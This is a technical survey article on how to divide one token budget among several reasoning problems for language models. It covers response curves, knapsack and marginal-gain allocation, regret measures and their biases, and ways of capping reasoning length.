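# Dividing one token budget among several reasoning problems: methods, trade-offs and failures

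## Why a shared budget changes the problem

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before giving a final answer. The working consists of reasoning tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Models usually solve more hard problems when they can generate more of these tokens, but every token costs money and takes time. When several problems share a limited token budget, someone or something has to decide which problems to attempt and how many tokens each one gets. Most of the research that directly addresses this decision appeared in 2026.

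### What reasoning tokens cost and what they buy

OpenAI trained its early reasoning model o1 by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. When answers can be checked, as in mathematics, a program can grade them. According to OpenAI's *o1* page, the resulting model produces a long internal chain of thought before it responds.

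A single problem may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide. Customers do not see the raw reasoning, but OpenAI bills them for it at the output rate. In the guide's sample usage record, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, which leaves 162 for the answer. At o1's list price of $60 per million output tokens, 20,000 reasoning tokens cost $1.20. Models generate tokens one after another, so at 100 tokens a second the same run takes more than three minutes. If the reasoning alone reaches the customer's output limit, generation stops, and the customer may pay for a response with no visible text.

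Extra tokens help because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token and can read back what it has already written. Writing out more steps therefore gives it more computation for the problem and a place to keep intermediate results. It can also try a second method or check the first. Extra tokens help little once the model has the right answer, or when it lacks a fact that the problem needs.

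Hard questions leave more room for reasoning to improve scores than easy ones do. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), most open models that answer without a reasoning phase scored above 90% on the easy questions, and all such models scored below 20% on the hard ones. Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking scored 97.4% on the easy questions, where reasoning could add at most 3 points, and 32.1% on the hard ones, where it could add up to 68.

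### Response curves

A response curve gives the probability that a given model solves a given problem, as a function of how many tokens it may use. The curve gives a probability because the same model writes different reasoning each time it attempts the same problem.

Much of the evidence comes from a few public test sets. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, and many papers use a sample of 500 of them, called MATH500. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a much harder contest for strong high-school students. Omni-MATH contains olympiad-level mathematics problems. GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

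Three shapes of curve come up again and again:

- **Early plateau.** In one easy problem from *CODA* (2026), a paper on matching computation to difficulty, a boy finds 65 wrappers and 5 bottle caps in a park, and the question is how many more wrappers than caps he found. One subtraction answers it. The curve jumps up almost at once and then stays flat.
- **Steady rise.** A long calculation offers many places to slip, and each further stretch of checking catches a few more errors.
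- **Nothing until a threshold.** If the shortest complete solution to a contest problem takes 5,000 tokens, a model that has to stop at 3,000 has nothing to show for them.

Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, measured how accuracy varies with answer length in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. They sampled 50 answers to each problem from the 2024 AIME and four to each problem from GSM8K and MATH500, sorted the answers by length and computed the accuracy in each length band. Very short answers consistently failed. Accuracy rose sharply past some minimum length, after which extra length helped little and sometimes reduced accuracy. These results suggest that the three shapes are largely parts of one S-shaped curve. A token limit far above what a GSM8K problem needs may still be below the minimum for an AIME problem.

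However, incorrect answers are often longer than correct ones, as the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, perhaps because a stuck model keeps writing. When answers are sorted by length, accuracy among the long ones is therefore a poor guide to how much a higher limit would help with a particular problem.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, avoided this problem by cutting the same piece of reasoning at many points. At each cut, they had the model answer 16 times from what it had written so far and recorded the share of correct answers. Across six open models and four groups of tests, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy had first reached its peak, and accuracy at the end was 9.03 percentage points below that peak. Some of the drop is probably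 due to chance, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be above the true value.

The averages also hide large differences between tests. On MATH500, 78.8% of the tokens came after the peak, but accuracy fell by only 1.83 points, which is a plateau. On the Diamond subset of GPQA, it fell by 16.98 points, so the curve turned down. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, working on AIME problems, peaked on average about two thirds of the way through its reasoning, which fits a long rise or a late threshold. Even for one model and one question, two runs differed on average by 20 percentage points in the share of tokens that came after the peak, so a response curve used for planning is an average over quite different runs.

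### Overthinking and underthinking

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping, or that makes the answer worse. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) describes an extreme case in which QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, produced 13 solutions in a single response. The two models in that study, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, tended to produce more solutions per response on easier test sets, where extra solutions help least.

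Some researchers use "underthinking" to mean too little reasoning on a hard problem, while *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) defines it as leaving promising lines of reasoning too early. For example, a model might start on the right substitution for a contest problem, drop it after a few lines for another idea, drop that one too, and never finish any of them. On hard test sets, wrong answers from the models in that study contained 225% more tokens than right ones and 418% more switches between thoughts. A larger budget is an obvious remedy for too little reasoning, but a model that keeps switching may just use the extra tokens to switch more.

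### Several problems under one limit

*ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares working under a shared budget to taking a timed exam. A student can read all the questions at the start but can only guess which ones he is able to solve and how much time they will need. Staying too long on a hard question may leave him no time for some easy ones, but he may also give up too soon on a question he could have solved.

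Their other example is a coding agent, a model that uses tools to work on software, which has to review a queue of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) on one usage budget. A routine change needs little analysis, while a subtle bug that spans several files may need far more. Because the reviews share that budget, the agent has to estimate which changes deserve a closer look and when to stop or postpone a review.

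In both cases a token has an opportunity cost, namely what it could have earned on some other problem. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose a model's chances of solving three problems are as follows, and that it solves none of them without any tokens:

| Tokens spent on the problem | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (early plateau) | 90% | 92% | 92% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
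| B (steady rise) | 15% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| C (threshold) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% |

With 6,000 tokens for each of the three problems, the model solves 2.62 of them on average. If the three share 6,000 tokens, an equal split gives each problem 2,000 and yields 1.22 correct answers on average. Spending 1,000 on A and 5,000 on C yields 1.70, but it means abandoning B, that is, deliberately giving it no tokens. If the shared budget shrinks to 5,000, the best plan changes. C no longer fits alongside A, so it is better to abandon C and spend 1,000 on A and 4,000 on B, which yields 1.50. B and C are the same problems under both budgets, so whether a problem is worth attempting depends on the other problems and on the total budget.

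A test that poses one problem at a time cannot detect any of this. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model taking such a test can spend its full allowance on every problem without considering the rest. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that separate budgets conceal whether a model can tell which problems are worth attempting, when to give up on one and when to return to it. Two models with the same score on single problems could score very differently when the problems share a budget. The issue fades when tokens are plentiful, and Wan and colleagues concede that overspending on easy questions may then matter little.

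### Shared quotas in practice

Tokens are often limited. Anthropic counts a subscriber's use of its chat site, its desktop app and its coding agent Claude Code towards one usage limit. Most paid plans have one allowance that resets every five hours and another that resets every week. A long debugging session can therefore leave less for other work.

It is harder to say how many people this affects. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Wang and colleagues cite that figure, along with a study of roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions, as a reason to study shared budgets. But the Codex figure doesn't show how many users run out of tokens. In the week the Codex study examined, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI ran no agents in parallel.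 Inside OpenAI, 28.6% ran five or more, but OpenAI doesn't limit its staff's usage, so the group with the most parallel work has no quota to divide.

*HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct case. In April 2026, they ran 11 Claude Code agents at once on a single account key. Three failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each, wasting about 135,000 in total. The total supply would have been enough for all 11, and Agyemang and colleagues believe that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures. The problem was the timing of requests rather than the division of tokens. Their remedy addresses both by spacing out requests and giving each agent a ceiling from a common pool of tokens, with a warning at 85% of the ceiling and a stop at 100%.

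### Who does the dividing

In the simplest arrangement, each problem has its own token limit, so there is no shared budget to divide. The `max_tokens` setting in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* guide works this way. It is a hard cap on the combined reasoning and answer for one request, and the model determines how long to reason within it. Tokens left unused on an easy problem do not carry over to a hard one.

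A scheduler, a program outside the model, can instead divide a pool of tokens among separate calls. Wan and colleagues built one that uses a small predictor to estimate from each question's text how many tokens it needs, then sets a limit for every question in the batch, including a limit of zero for some. Other schedulers allocate attempts using repeated sampling, in which a model answers the same problem several times independently and a vote or a checker picks one answer. A scheduler can compare all the problems in a batch, but before the first attempt it can judge them only by the text of the questions.

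In the third arrangement, the model divides the budget itself within one response or working session. In the exams of Fan and colleagues, the model receives all the questions and their point values at once and writes a single stretch of reasoning under one cap. It may skip questions, reorder them or come back to them. The model can adjust the division based on how its attempt is going, information that a scheduler doesn't have in advance, but any planning it writes out uses up the same budget.

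Commercial products have begun to offer something similar. With Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a developer sets one token total for everything a model does in response to a user's message, including its tool calls, and the model receives a running countdown. The total is advisory, so the model may overshoot it. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes an enforced cap on the cost of a whole session, including every thread of work in it.

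A model can also learn to divide a budget. Zhao and colleagues start with supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of the desired output. Each example begins with either a label for how many tokens the solution should take or a decision to skip the problem. They then use reinforcement learning on sets of three problems that share a limit of 1,024 tokens, typically enough for two full solutions.

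## How the best division and the loss against it are defined

Measuring the loss from a poor division requires knowing the best score that the budget allowed. With a few problems and known response curves, finding that score takes only arithmetic. But nobody knows real curves exactly, and researchers have built their reference scores in different ways, so a regret of 20% can mean quite different things in different papers.

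### The choice as a knapsack problem

In the knapsack problem, a hiker has a bag of limited capacity and a pile of items, each with a weight and a value, and wants the most valuable load that fits. The multiple-choice version sorts the items into groups and lets the hiker take only one from each. Dividing a shared token budget among reasoning problems has the same structure. Each problem is a group, and its items are the different numbers of tokens the model could use on it, including zero. An item's weight is that number of tokens, and its value is the chance that the model solves the problem with that many.

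Let qᵢ(b) be the height of problem i's response curve at b tokens, and let B be the shared budget. The best division is the choice of one level bᵢ for each problem that makes

q₁(b₁) + q₂(b₂) + … + qₙ(bₙ)

as large as possible while b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ stays at or below B. The sum is the expected number of correct answers. If the problems carry different points, one multiplies each chance by the points at stake. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out this formulation for a service that answers many queries from one pool of computation.

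Take three problems, a budget of 12,000 tokens and these invented chances of success:

| Tokens spent on the problem | 0 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 80% | 90% | 92% |
| B | 0% | 20% | 60% | 85% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 5% | 95% |

An equal split gives each problem 4,000 tokens and yields 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.05 = 1.55 correct answers on average. The best division spends 2,000 on A, 2,000 on B and 8,000 on C, which yields 0.80 + 0.20 + 0.95 = 1.95. Checking all 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of levels confirms this.

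Wang and colleagues check every combination in R³-Bench, where six problems with six levels each give 46,656 combinations. This is impractical for a hundred problems, and the multiple-choice knapsack is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large instance quickly. But token budgets are whole numbers of modest size, which makes dynamic programming practical. The method finds the best score for every possible budget using only problem A, then uses those results to do the same for A and B together, and so on. With 100 problems, six levels each and a budget counted in 1,000 blocks, this takes about 600,000 small steps, which a computer finishes almost at once. Knowing the curves is usually harder than computing the best division from them.

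This formulation also fixes the whole division in advance, whereas a solver gets new information as it works. Zhao and colleagues therefore use an ordered, stochastic version of the knapsack problem. Their model must answer the problems in a fixed order without going back, and the number of tokens an attempt uses is known only after the attempt is made.

A solver that adjusts its division as it works can beat the best fixed division. Suppose the solver in the example starts with C and can tell when C is solved. In 5% of cases it finishes C after 4,000 tokens, which leaves 8,000 for A and B. Together they then yield 1.50 instead of 1.00, which raises the average from 1.95 to 1.975. A solver that adapts well could therefore, in principle, have negative regret against the best fixed division.

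### Spending where the next tokens gain most

A simpler method is the marginal-gain rule, often called the greedy rule, which starts with no tokens assigned and repeatedly gives the next block of tokens to the problem where it adds most to the expected score. It finds the best division if every curve has diminishing returns, meaning that each block spent on a problem adds no more than the block before it.

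Suppose the budget is 12 equal blocks of tokens, and we list how much each successive block would add on each problem. No division can gain more than the sum of the 12 largest entries on the list. In general, those 12 may not form a valid division, because a problem can receive its third block only after its first two. With diminishing returns, however, the first two blocks add at least as much as the third, so working down the list from the largest gain reaches them first. The greedy rule therefore collects the 12 largest gains, and no other division can do better.

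When the curves are smooth and the blocks very small, every problem that receives tokens and could use more has the same marginal gain per token in the best division. If two such problems had different marginal gains, moving a token from the one with the lower gain to the other would raise the score. The shared marginal gain is called the shadow price, and it equals the extra expected score from adding one token to the total budget. A problem is abandoned when even its first token would add less than the shadow price.

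The shadow price makes it possible to treat each problem separately. If λ is the price of a token, the best level for problem i is the one that maximises

qᵢ(bᵢ) − λbᵢ

and this calculation involves no other problem. A scheduler can try a price, add up how many tokens the problems would take at that price, and then raise or lower the price until the total matches the budget. Wan and colleagues build their scheduler around such a price.

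The marginal-gain rule is much older than language models. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, applied it to an example in which a robot with a single processor has to classify each object on a conveyor belt before it reaches the end. Longer analysis of an image makes a correct classification more likely, but objects arrive at irregular intervals and have to share the processor. Dean and Boddy used the term "deliberation scheduling" for the problem of deciding what to think about and when.

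They also introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that one can suspend and resume with negligible overhead, that returns some answer whenever it stops, and whose answers improve with time in a well-behaved way. Each procedure's performance profile gives the usefulness of its answer as a function of the time spent on it. A response curve is a performance profile with tokens in place of time.

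For profiles with diminishing returns, Dean and Boddy's algorithm gives each short slice of processor time to the procedure whose answer is improving fastest. Making the slices short enough brings the result arbitrarily close to the optimum. Because the objects have different deadlines, the algorithm starts with the period before the last deadline, when only one object still needs a decision, and works backwards. Problems that share a token budget have no separate deadlines, so the greedy rule of giving each slice to the fastest-improving answer is enough.

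Several of their assumptions are less likely to hold for language models. They assumed that more thinking never makes an answer worse, but Guan and colleagues found that accuracy on GPQA fell well before the reasoning ended. They also ignored the time spent on scheduling, which is reasonable when a small program outside the model does the scheduling, but not when the model writes its plan with tokens from the shared budget.

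### How thresholds break the rule

The three-problem example does not have diminishing returns everywhere. These are the gains in expected score per 1,000 tokens at each step:

| Step | 0 to 2,000 | 2,000 to 4,000 | 4,000 to 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.0625 |
| C | 0 | 0.025 | 0.225 |

The greedy rule first gives A 2,000 tokens, at a gain of 0.40 per thousand. B's first step then has the highest gain, at 0.10, and its second step has a gain of 0.20, so B gets 4,000. B's last step has a gain of 0.0625, slightly more than the 0.05 for A's next step, so B's total rises to 8,000. The remaining 2,000 tokens go to A, which ends with 4,000, and the final score is 1.75. C gets no tokens because its first 2,000 would add nothing, even though 8,000 would add 0.95.

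Valuing a jump of any length by its average gain makes the greedy rule look further ahead, but does not bring it to the optimum here. C's jump from zero to 8,000 tokens averages 0.95 / 8, or about 0.119 per thousand tokens, which beats the last steps of both A and B. But B's jump from zero to 4,000 averages 0.15, so the rule takes it first. Once A has 2,000 tokens and B has 4,000, only 6,000 remain, too few for C's jump. The rule then takes the smaller steps and ends at 1.75 again. To reach the optimum, it would have to take 2,000 tokens back from B, at a loss of 0.40, to make room for C, but it never takes tokens back.

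Prices have the same problem. At a price just above 0.119 per 1,000 tokens, A gets 2,000 tokens, B gets 4,000 and C gets none, for a total of 6,000. Just below that price, C also gets 8,000, raising the total to 14,000. No single price allocates exactly 12,000. The optimum also gives B 2,000 tokens, which no price would produce. B's first 2,000 tokens gain only 0.10 per thousand, while the next 2,000 gain 0.20, so whenever 2,000 is worth buying, 4,000 is better.

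Adding one token to this budget would not change the best score, but adding 2,000 would raise it from 1.95 to 2.35, a gain of 0.20 per thousand tokens. Removing 2,000 would lower it to 1.75, a loss of only 0.10 per thousand. With diminishing returns, the next 2,000 tokens could not add more to the score than the last 2,000 did.

This matters less when there are more problems. Suppose C could receive 6,000 of the 8,000 tokens its jump requires and gain three quarters of the 0.95. The total would be 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.71 = 2.11, and no real division can exceed this relaxed optimum. Such a solution needs to split at most one problem, however many there are. If the scheduler keeps that problem at the lower of its two levels, it loses at most one correct answer. That is a large loss with three problems, where the division that leaves C at its lower level scores only 1.40, but it hardly matters with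 a thousand. If the curves are known, thresholds are therefore a much more serious difficulty for a six-question exam than for a service that divides tokens among thousands of queries.

Dean and Boddy made the same distinction. They described "one-shot" procedures, which yield nothing until a fixed time has passed and their full value afterwards. C is close to this. For such procedures they replaced the greedy rule with scheduling methods that run in pseudo-polynomial time, meaning that the work grows with the size of the time budget, as in the dynamic programming described above. They also argued that one-shot procedures often perform poorly when the available time varies, and recommended replacing them with anytime algorithms, which in effect changes the curves so that the budget is easy to divide.

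### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald gave a more general account in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about how to reason. They treat a computation as an action like any other and define its value as the expected improvement in the final decision minus a penalty for the time the computation takes.

In *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter from the book *Do the Right Thing*, Liu (1999) writes that computing is not worthwhile when the time it takes outweighs the gain or when it cannot make a difference. The second case applies to a model that has found the right answer and would keep it after any amount of checking. Further reasoning would then have no value even if tokens were unlimited.

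With a shared budget, the time cost becomes an opportunity cost, which the shadow price measures. Suppose the shadow price is 0.119 of expected score per thousand tokens. Raising A from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens adds 0.10 to the expected score, but the extra tokens are worth about 0.24 at that price, so a solver should stop at 2,000. If A were the only problem, the extra tokens would be worth spending.

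Thresholds are a problem for this approach too. The next 2,000 tokens spent on C have no value by themselves, so a reasoner that evaluates one step at a time would never start work on C. It would have to evaluate whole sequences of steps, which takes more computation, and that computation must also be rationed.

### Four measures of the loss

"Regret" refers to several calculations, whose differences can be illustrated with a simple solver. The solver works through three problems in order and spends up to 8,000 tokens on each, so with a budget of 12,000 it spends 8,000 on the first, 4,000 on the second and none on the third. It scores 0.92 + 0.60 = 1.52 if the easy problem comes first (A, B, C) and 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55 if the hard one comes first (C, B, A).

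**Normalised regret and triage efficiency.** *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tests whether a model can plan how to divide a token budget before it starts work. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta first run the model once on each problem and record whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used. They then give the model a pool of about 30 problems and a budget, and it returns an ordered list of problems to attempt with a number of tokens for each. They score this plan against the recorded runs, without running the model on the problems again.

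Each plan is scored under two sets of rules. When the allocations are advisory, each problem on the list uses as many tokens as its recorded run did, and scoring stops at the first problem that doesn't fit in the remaining budget. When the allocations are binding, a problem earns its point only if its allocation is at least as large as the recorded token count, and the whole allocation is deducted from the budget either way. If a successful run took 3,100 tokens, an allocation of 3,000 earns no point and wastes all 3,000 tokens, while an allocation of 5,000 earns the point and wastes 1,900.

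The oracle in TRIAGE picks the set of recorded successes that earns the most points within the budget. Every problem is worth one point, so this just means taking the successful runs from the cheapest upwards until the budget runs out. The regret is then

normalised regret = (oracle score − achieved score) / oracle score.

Triage efficiency adds a lower reference, the average score of 1,000 random orders:

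triage efficiency = (achieved score − random score) / (oracle score − random score).

An efficiency of 1 means the method scores the same as the oracle, 0 means it scores the same as random order, and a negative value means it scores worse than random order. If the budget covers every problem, the oracle and random order score the same and the efficiency is undefined, so Al Nazi and Roy Dipta use normalised regret instead.

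In the example, the best division scores 1.95, which serves as the oracle. The hard-first solver scores 1.55, so its normalised regret is (1.95 − 1.55) / 1.95, or 21%. The solver's average over all six possible orders is 1.42. Using that average as the random score gives the hard-first order a triage efficiency of 0.24. The greedy division has a normalised regret of 10% and a triage efficiency of 0.62.

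A plan with binding allocations can have a negative efficiency because of bad token estimates, even if it chooses and orders problems better than chance. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta compute the random score under the advisory rules and use it for both advisory and binding allocations, so the plan is compared with random orders that didn't depend on estimating how many tokens each problem would need.

The **Gap Ratio** used by Wang and colleagues is the same fraction as normalised regret, (oracle score − contest score) / oracle score, where the contest score is the model's score when six problems share a budget. They run each problem separately, five times at each of five token limits, which range from 5% to 80% of the tokens the model uses on a whole contest without a limit. The share of successes at each limit gives an estimated response curve for each problem, and they compute the oracle score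 by solving the multiple-choice knapsack on these curves. This oracle can therefore vary how many tokens each problem gets, while the oracle in TRIAGE can only include or omit a recorded run.

The prompt contains one problem in the separate runs and all six in the contest, but the longer prompt probably explains little of the gap. When Wang and colleagues showed two models all six problems but asked them to solve only one, accuracy was on average 1.1 percentage points lower than with the problem alone.

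Both measures are fractions of the oracle score, so losses of the same size can look different. Losing 0.40 correct answers is a regret of 21% when the oracle score is 1.95, but 50% when it is 0.80. This matters most under tight budgets, where oracle scores are low.

**Reference-order regret.** Zhao and colleagues compare a model with itself. They give it the same problems in two orders, one of them from easy to hard, and compute

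reference-order regret = (easy-first score − score in the given order) / easy-first score.

The hard-first solver in the example has a reference-order regret of (1.52 − 1.55) / 1.52, or about −2%. By this measure the solver loses nothing, but its score is a fifth below the best possible. The measure misses this loss because the solver divides the budget badly in both orders and happens to score almost the same in each. Zhao and colleagues present the measure as a test of sensitivity to problem order and note that it can be negative. It does not measure how far a model is from the best division.

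Reference-order regret can improve while the score gets worse, so it is informative only alongside the score. In one setting, having a small model estimate its token needs before answering cut its reference-order regret from 0.17 to 0.05, but its score fell from 0.60 to 0.43 out of 3.

**Cumulative regret.** Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, measure the loss within a single problem. They cut a model's reasoning into episodes, for example at words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" that mark a change of direction. After each episode, they stop the reasoning and make the model answer from what it has so far. The measure adds up the shortfalls:

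cumulative regret = the sum, over all episodes, of (the best achievable chance of success by that point − the model's chance of success at that point).

The best achievable chance is that of the best model one could get for that number of episodes by training the same base model further. Suppose three episodes on problem B end at 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and the best achievable chances there are 50%, 80% and 90%. B's actual chances are 20%, 60% and 85%, so the shortfalls are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, and the cumulative regret is 0.55. A model that reached the same final 85% sooner would have lower cumulative regret.

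In practice, the best achievable model is not available for comparison. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this and instead examine how accuracy changes as they allow more episodes. Cumulative regret also does not show whether a model used its tokens on the right problem. It is still relevant to the division, because a model with low cumulative regret makes progress early, which leaves fewer thresholds that could cause a scheduler to make mistakes.

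For the hard-first solver, the measures give these values:

| Measure | Reference | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised regret | Best selection from one recorded run per problem | 21% |
| Triage efficiency | The same oracle, and the average of random orders | 0.24 |
| Gap Ratio | Best division on curves estimated from five runs per limit | 21% |
| Reference-order regret | The same solver, from easy to hard | −2% |
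| Cumulative regret | Best achievable progress on one problem | Does not apply to a set of problems |

Normalised regret and Gap Ratio agree here only because the example supplies the true chances of success. With recorded runs they would usually differ.

### Why oracles built from a few runs score too high

An oracle that selects recorded successes benefits from luck that no planner could have predicted. Suppose each of ten problems takes 1,000 tokens, the model has a 50% chance of solving each one, and the budget is 5,000 tokens. Every plan that attempts five problems scores 2.5 on average, and no plan can do better.

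Suppose one run of each problem is recorded and an oracle then chooses five. On average five of the ten runs succeed, and the oracle picks only from those, for an average score of 4.4. A planner that made no mistakes would appear to have lost 43% of the achievable score, but the whole measured loss comes from the oracle choosing after seeing the results. The planner's triage efficiency would average about zero, because random order does just as well.

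A model's chance of solving a real problem is not always 50%, but for many problems the outcome is far from certain. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared the result of a single run with a model's accuracy over 100 runs of the same question. Among trivia questions that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct got wrong in the single run, its accuracy over many runs ranged from 0% to 100%. If the true chance of success is μ, the share of successes in k runs has a variance of μ(1 − μ)/k. For a 50% chance, the standard deviation is 22 percentage points with five runs and 5 points with 100.

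Yang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of information for dividing a budget of repeated attempts. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH500, a division based on single outcomes solved fewer problems than one based on accuracy over many runs. So a division that relies on lucky runs does worse when the model tries again. An oracle's score doesn't show this, because its division is scored on the same runs used to choose it.

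Taking five runs at each limit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model's true chance on some problem is 50% at all five of the limits in R³-Bench. Each measured rate will be too high or too low, and the highest of the five will be 75% on average. An oracle with enough budget to choose freely would pick that one. Wang and colleagues don't require the measured curves to rise with the budget, so their oracle can also pick a low limit that did well by chance.

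The equal split in R³-Bench benefits from luck even more. Wang and colleagues count a problem as solved if any of its 25 recorded runs succeeded using no more than a sixth of the budget, rather than running the model again with that limit. If all 25 runs were short enough, a problem with a 10% chance of being solved in each run would count as solved 93% of the time. When the equal split beats a model's own division, part of its advantage may come from this way of counting.

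Other errors make the oracle's score too low. An oracle with only a few limits to choose from has to assign the 40% level to a problem that needs only 25%. A fixed division also ignores what a solver could gain by adapting as it works. Wang and colleagues say their oracle should not be read as a theoretical upper bound because of the coarse limits and sampling error, and they describe the gap as a diagnostic.

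One remedy is to choose the division with one set of runs and score it on a fresh set, which gives a fair estimate of what that division achieves. But its average score can't exceed that of the true best division, so regret measured against it would tend to be too small. Reference-order regret avoids the whole problem because it selects nothing from recorded runs, but it doesn't compare results with the best division.

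The bias also differs between models. It is largest for problems that a model solves about half the time and disappears for those it always or never solves. Two models could divide a budget equally well and still have different Gap Ratios because one is less consistent from run to run.

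## Setting a token limit for a single problem

The best division of a shared budget gives each problem a number of tokens, such as 2,000 for one and 8,000 for another. The model must then be made to use about that many tokens on each problem, and to use them well. Researchers have tried stopping the model at the limit, stating the limit in the prompt, training the model to respect a limit, and adjusting the model's choice of words as it writes. They tested these methods on different models and problems, so accuracy figures are comparable only within a study.

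### Stopping the model from outside

A model never exceeds a hard cap, but if it has no information about the cap, generation may stop halfway through a calculation.

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, which can get an answer from unfinished reasoning. When the reasoning reaches the limit, a program inserts the marker that normally ends the reasoning phase, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model gives its best answer so far. The program can also lengthen the reasoning by blocking the end marker when the model would otherwise stop early and adding the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after "Wait" it reread the word and corrected the count to three.

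The model in *s1*, s1-32B, is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 worked problems. Blocking the end marker raised its score on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems. The score levelled off after six extensions, and too many extensions could send the model into repetitive loops. *s1* also tried sampling answers repeatedly until one was short enough. For a limit of 3,500 tokens, this took an average of 655 tries.

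Stopping a model early can greatly reduce its accuracy. *SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested a small model, E1-Math-1.5B, with hard caps on its reasoning and a separate allowance of 1,000 tokens for the answer. The model solved 72.5% of MATH500 with a cap of 4,000 reasoning tokens but only 35.5% with a cap of 500.

### When reasoning and answer share a cap

The loss is larger when one cap covers both the reasoning and the answer, because the reasoning can use up the tokens the answer needs. *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss with Qwen3-8B, an open model that can either reason first or answer directly. With a 512-token limit, its direct answers to GSM8K problems averaged 152 tokens, enough for a few lines of working.

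| Test and token limit | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% |
| GSM8K, 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% |
| MATH500, 2,048 | 68.4% | 54.8% |
| MATH500, 4,096 | 68.6% | 71.0% |

To explain these figures, Nie and colleagues split the runs into those that finish within the limit and those that the cap cuts off. If F(b) is the share of runs that finish within b tokens, then

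accuracy at b = F(b) × accuracy of finished runs + (1 − F(b)) × accuracy of cut-off runs.

On GSM8K with a 512-token limit, 37.4% of the runs finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. Only 31.8% of the cut-off runs were correct, even though the grading program searched their text for an answer and took the last number if it found none. Overall accuracy, the weighted average of the two rates, was 56.9%. The share of runs that finish and the accuracy of each group are therefore useful to measure before choosing a limit. Runs that finish early are mostly on easier problems, so the cut-off runs would not necessarily have been 99% correct with more tokens.

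Reasoning first overtakes answering directly at a crossover budget, where

F(b) = (direct accuracy − cut-off accuracy) / (finished accuracy − cut-off accuracy).

With the GSM8K values at 512 tokens, this gives (0.931 − 0.318) / (0.990 − 0.318), or 0.91, so about nine runs in ten would have to finish. In practice, the two modes reached equal accuracy at 2,048 tokens, where reasoning used 744 tokens on average and direct answers used 153. On MATH500, the crossover seems to lie between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, though reasoning's 2.4-point lead at 4,096 could be due to chance. Across five non-mathematical tasks, the crossover ranged from about 512 tokens for evaluating Boolean expressions to more than 2,048 for judgements about causes.

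Larger models did not do better. Qwen3.5-27B produces longer reasoning, and only 0.7% of its GSM8K runs finished within 512 tokens. Even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, it scored 87.5% with reasoning and 98.0% without.

If a scheduler uses only the response curve for reasoning, a problem may seem to need thousands of tokens for any chance of success, even though a direct answer would have a fair chance with 150. A more useful curve shows the success rate of the better mode, reasoning or direct answering, at each token limit.

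Nie and colleagues also tested a remedy that gives the reasoning and the answer separate limits. If the cap cuts off the reasoning, a second call in direct mode reads the partial reasoning and writes an answer. They tried this on 106 MATH500 problems that the model had failed to finish in a short direct attempt. A cap of 1,024 tokens always cut off the reasoning on these problems, and the remedy raised accuracy from 10.4% to 35.8%. On all 500 problems, a stronger version with up to 4,096 reasoning tokens reached 78.8%. It generated 2,645 tokens per problem, or 3,931 counting the partial reasoning that the second call reads. Budget forcing also leaves room for an answer, so it avoids part of the loss caused by the cap, but it still interrupts the reasoning.

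### Stating a limit in the prompt

In budget-conditioned generation, the model is given its token limit in advance, so it can use a shorter method from the start. The simplest way to do this is to state the limit in the prompt. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early version called TALE, which first prompts the model to estimate the minimum number of tokens a question needs. It then repeats the question with an instruction to use fewer tokens than that estimate.

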